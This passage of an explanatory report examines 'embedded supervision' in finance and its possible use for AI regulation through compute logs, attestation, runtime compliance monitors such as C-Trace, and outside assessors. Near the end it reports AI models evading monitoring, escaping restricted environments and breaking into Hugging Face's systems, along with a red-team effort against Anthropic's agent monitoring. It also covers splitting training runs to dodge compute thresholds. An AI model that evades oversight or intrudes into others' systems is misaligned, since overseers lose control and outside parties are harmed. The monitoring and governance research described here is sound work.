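A valid proof can still rest on false client details, and the project did not cover how banks establish a customer's identity or find out who ultimately owns a company. It also encoded only rules that can be expressed as numbers or lists, and banks remain responsible for interpreting the law. The project excluded an Australian duty to report a transaction within 10 business days because the duty arises after the payment, although Auer most wants to replace this kind of reporting.

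The BIS Innovation Hub also left open who would be liable if a bank applied an outdated rule or relied on another bank's faulty check. It says that *Project Mandala* might lower compliance costs but that this needs more analysis. The participating central banks did not commit to using it. In November 2025 the Hub announced a second phase, which will try to measure the benefits. France, India, Kuwait and the Philippines have joined, and South Korea is no longer among the listed partners.

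### Bermuda's pilot

The Bermuda Monetary Authority, Bermuda's financial regulator, uses Auer's term "embedded supervision" for something stricter than he proposed. Its *Call for Proposal* (2025) defines the term as building oversight into a platform so that requirements "are inherently enforced in real-time". In November 2025, the Bermuda Monetary Authority (2025) announced that a first pilot was under way and that the results would directly influence its policy on decentralised finance.

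Chainlink (2026), a supplier of oracles, announced in May 2026 that four companies had completed a trial. A company needed a digital credential confirming its legal identity before it could issue coins. A fund administrator, Apex Group, supplied reserve figures from an outside custodian, and Chainlink's oracles passed them to a smart contract, which blocked new coins if the reserves were too low. Other software monitored the ledger and sent alerts within 250 to 500 milliseconds of a transaction entering it.

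Getting reserve figures from a custodian through an independent administrator is a clear improvement on Pyxtrial, where issuers supplied their own. But fast alerts are not necessarily trustworthy, because an alert about missing reserves can only be as up to date as the custodian's figures. Refusing to create new coins does not help people who already hold coins when the reserves lose value. The identity check covered the issuer but not everyone who might hold its coins.

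The pilot ran on Ethereum test networks, where the coins have no real value. Nobody could profit from cheating, so the pilot could not show how the system would perform when someone had a reason to attack it. The companies, which sell this technology, published the speed of the alerts but not how many transactions they tested, how many breaches the system missed or how many false alarms it raised.

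The system is not yet in use. The Royal Gazette's *BMA and partners advance new digital asset supervision model* reported in mid-May 2026 that the companies were still working with the regulator towards a phased introduction. According to Chainlink, the introduction will begin with checks on issuers' identities and licences, which are simpler to automate than most financial rules.

### Auer's view since the trials

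In his 2022 revision, Auer stresses that embedded supervision "goes much further than simply reading a distributed ledger". He wrote this before the Commission ordered its study and before the BIS and Bermuda published their results, but he does not appear to have changed his view since.

None of the trials tested the incentives meant to make the ledger trustworthy. The Commission's consultants and the Pyxtrial team read existing blockchains without calculating the cost of rewriting them, and Mandala relies on signatures from known banks. Nobody has measured how much verification capital a real market would need, or whether firms would try to bribe verifiers once a supervisor was watching. Auer also says lawmakers would have to let ownership change hands without a central registry, which a technical trial cannot settle.

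## Applying the idea to AI regulation

Auer's paper seems to have had little or no direct influence on AI governance, and no known work in that field builds on it. *Technical Insights on Blockchain's Role in Financial Systems* (2024) uses the phrase "embedded supervision", but for tokenised markets. Marino and Lane, who want algorithms to handle AI compliance, do not cite Auer. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier reach a related idea in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, apparently also without citing him.

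Wladawsky-Berger's summary of Robert Mahari and Alex Pentland's work at MIT on "regulation by design" does not mention Auer either. Their idea is closer to compliance by design and depends on three conditions: regulators must agree on specific goals, there must be a way to measure success, and someone must audit whether developers optimised for those measures. The need for an audit again raises the question of why anyone should trust the evidence, which Auer's model tries to answer. Marco Almada argues that real uses of machine learning seldom meet the conditions for regulation by design, though the approach can help with well-defined problems that can be expressed clearly in software.

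### The analogy, part by part

AI companies already produce records that could serve the same purpose as Auer's ledger. A training log shows how a model was made, computing records show which chips ran and for how long, and an agent's action record shows which tools it used.

| Auer's market | Possible AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger of trades | Training logs, computing records, agents' action records | One company usually writes them |
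| Verifiers with money at stake | Attestation, such as a signature from trusted hardware | No verifier loses a stake if the record is false |
| Capital-ratio calculation | A program that checks records against rules | Many duties have no formula |
| Oracles for prices and ratings | Test results, labels on data, the system's stated purpose | The company often supplies these too |

The analogy works best for rules about quantities. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Suppose that a company trains a model for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. These numbers are invented. The total is:

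10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 5,184,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

A program could calculate this from a data centre's records much as Auer's supervisor calculates a capital ratio. But if the company splits the run equally between three cloud providers, each provider sees only about 6.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares this with splitting up payments to avoid money-laundering checks. Ansari cites an analysis which found that the training of the language model BLOOM could in theory be hidden as 58 smaller runs.

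A complete count of a model's training can also miss an important contribution from another model. A developer could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that stays below the threshold and has a fully accurate training log.

### Who writes the record

When A sells B a loan in Auer's market, both sign the entry recording the sale, and each has a reason to object if it is wrong. A developer that writes its own training log has no counterparty who would lose money and complain if the log left out a failed safety test.

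Cloud bills come closest to a record kept by parties with opposed interests. The provider wants to charge for every hour of chip use, and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't use. According to Ansari, providers already collect most of the data a regulator would need for basic monitoring. But bills show how much computing a customer bought, not whether the resulting model is safe, and they do not cover computers a developer owns.

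AI agents that pay one another on a blockchain would also leave a shared record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that supervisors would still need structured logs, not just tools for looking up transactions. A payment entry can show that one agent paid another, but not why, or whether the paying agent's owner had authorised it.

Some proposals would bring AI records closer to Auer's design. *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (2026) proposes distributed-ledger audit trails for AI used in finance in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. This could make later changes to a record easier to detect, but it would not show whether the record was accurate to begin with. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes that regulators run their own AI agents to read anonymised operating data from many financial firms and look for risks across the system. This resembles Auer's supervisor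 more than most AI proposals do, although the firms would still produce the data.

An AI system under supervision may itself interfere with the record, a problem Auer did not have to consider. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI models inside leading companies evaded monitoring and escaped restricted environments. The record therefore needs protection from the AI as well as from the company.

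### Attestation in place of verifiers

Attestation could show that a record came from a particular machine running particular software. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, contains secret keys fused in at manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software has a valid signature, and it can then issue a signed report that others can verify. But Ansari notes that this protection did not yet cover many chips working together, and the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands.

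Another method, proof of learning, checks the training itself. The developer regularly saves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and records which data it used between saves. A verifier can repeat a few stretches of the training and check whether the results match the saved weights. The method is not yet secure and efficient enough for regulators to rely on.

Ansari reviewed the published research on 20 hardware mechanisms and rated how close each is to use. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Some mechanisms have several versions with different ratings, so the table gives only examples.

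| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term, needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers, locating chips by signal delay |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of training, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

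The monitoring tools usable now mostly show roughly how much computing takes place. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work. Tamper-resistant counters would give better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

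Ansari thinks the hardware can be breakable as long as cheating costs companies more than complying and tampering by governments leaves evidence. This is close to Auer's condition that rewriting the ledger must never be profitable. But Auer can calculate how much capital is enough because he assumes a limit on how much can be lost on each contract. There is no obvious limit on what a developer might gain by hiding a dangerous model or an illegal training run, and Ansari does not estimate one.

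### What a program can check

Marino and Lane propose two programs. An "Inspector" checks whether an AI system complies with the rules, and a "Mechanic" repairs whatever the Inspector finds wrong, for instance by removing bad data and retraining the model. The Inspector then checks again. If the two get stuck in a loop, the overall system may pause the AI.

The Inspector's information must meet three requirements, each of which has a counterpart in finance:

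- **Comprehensive.** It must cover everything relevant to the rules. Otherwise the Inspector may pass a system that breaks them, just as a ledger misses a bank's paper loans.
- **Concurrent.** It must describe the system as it is now. The Pyxtrial trial showed how old reserve figures can produce both false alarms and missed shortfalls.
- **Attestable.** Someone must be able to verify it, including when it comes from an outside supplier of data or models. Marino and Lane call doing this remotely an open problem.

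A regulator could run the Inspector while the developer keeps the Mechanic. This arrangement would be closest to embedded supervision, since Auer's supervisor also checks without making repairs. However, an outside Inspector may have too little access to the system to specify exactly what the Mechanic should fix.

Marino and Lane describe a research agenda, not a working product. They propose testing such programs on snapshots of complete AI systems that human experts have labelled as compliant or not. They concede that experts may disagree about the labels and that there are no agreed measures for properties such as bias. A duty to manage risks adequately also lacks a formula like the one used to calculate a capital ratio.

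Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built and tested a narrower tool called C-Trace. It checks four duties from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, while an agent is working. In their main example, a shop's customer-service agent would break them as follows:

- **Consent:** it sends a marketing email to a customer who has not opted in.
- **Purpose limitation:** it exports customer data for analytics, a purpose that the shop never declared.
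- **Data minimisation:** it collects a date of birth to process a refund.
- **Erasure:** it repeats a customer's details after the customer has asked for their deletion.

C-Trace records each message and tool use as an entry, labelled with the kinds of personal data involved and the purpose. It checks the entry against the rules and earlier events, then allows the action, blocks it or removes the unnecessary data. Because it can block actions, it is a form of compliance by design. Only the shop's own opt-in system can record consent, so a customer telling the agent that they have already agreed does not change the result.

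The researchers tested four agents, for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. They tested each one on 400 conversations designed to cause a violation and 100 harmless ones. All four agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, which the researchers set up not to refuse requests. Without a monitor, some kinds of attack succeeded every time. Microsoft's Presidio, a standard detector of personal data, stopped many attempts to collect too much data but missed nearly all the consent violations, because it does not keep track of earlier parts of a conversation.

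C-Trace blocked every violation and raised no false alarms when its data labels were perfect. The researchers then removed some labels in one test, which caused missed violations, and added wrong ones in another, which caused false alarms. The table gives the worst result for any agent.

| Rate of label errors | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
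| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The perfect score mainly shows that the rules work as written. How well C-Trace would do in practice depends on whether the labels are accurate, which is its version of the oracle problem. The law can also be unclear. A separate AI judge given only the text of the GDPR matched the researchers' test on 88% of violations overall but only 71% of those about consent. C-Trace also does not cover duties that concern the whole organisation, such as reporting data breaches.

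C-Trace records every action, including those it blocks, and an auditor can run the same rules on the stored record. The auditor's results matched the live ones on all 720 test records. This would let an outsider check the company's conclusions, much as a supervisor can recalculate a capital ratio. But this check would not show that the record was complete, because the company's own software writes and labels it.

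For duties with no formula, a language model could judge compliance instead. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tried this with four small models and 49 labelled examples covering five regulatory criteria. The models agreed with the labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models might well do better. Dussert suggests sending a case to a human when the models disagree, but that would not catch mistakes they all make.

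### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier focus more on the cost of compliance than on whether regulators can trust a company's records. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, they predict that AI will do more and more compliance work, such as testing models, watching for incidents and writing reports. They therefore propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once software can do most of the work of complying with it.

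Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that could make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Today human experts do much of the testing for this ability, which a large company may be able to afford but a small one may not. The law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that met these conditions:

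- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of models outside the law and misses no more than 1% of those covered.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model and is available to every firm on fair terms.
- It gives a summary that a person can easily review.

The human review would matter even with such low error rates. Suppose regulators test 1,000 models and the law covers 10 of them. A test that only just met the limits would correctly flag about 10 models and mistakenly flag about 10 of the other 990, so about half of the flagged models would not be covered by the law.

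Auer worries that compliance costs favour large firms, as do O'Keefe and Frazier. Auer would have supervisors read the market's own records. O'Keefe and Frazier would have AI do the compliance work and delay the rule until it can. They argue that this would limit the cost for every regulated firm, whereas many current AI proposals exempt firms that spend less on computing. None of the three estimates how much firms would save.

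They concede several objections. AI systems could gain dangerous abilities before the software that makes the rule cheap to follow exists, and the law would then take effect too late. Policymakers would also struggle to measure how much a tool saves, or to predict whether firms would save the same amount. Firms would still have to pay for physical security and tests that need human judgement, and observe any waiting period the law requires. Someone could also use an automated pathogen test as a training signal to make a model more dangerous.

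O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that firms using an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections, or that courts could presume they complied. A firm would lose this protection if it gave the tool misleading information, but fewer inspections would make the deception harder to discover.

### Logs and human assessors

Current law requires logs but does not give supervisors a live feed of them. Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so companies hold the records of their own systems.

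These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work inside the companies. After two short assessments in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information.

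These assessors can look for things missing from the records. Charnock and colleagues report that in a first trial in March 2026, one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. A program that only read the system's output might have missed them, because actions that escape monitoring may not appear in that output. Assessors can also question staff and request more documents.

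But people cannot read everything. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.
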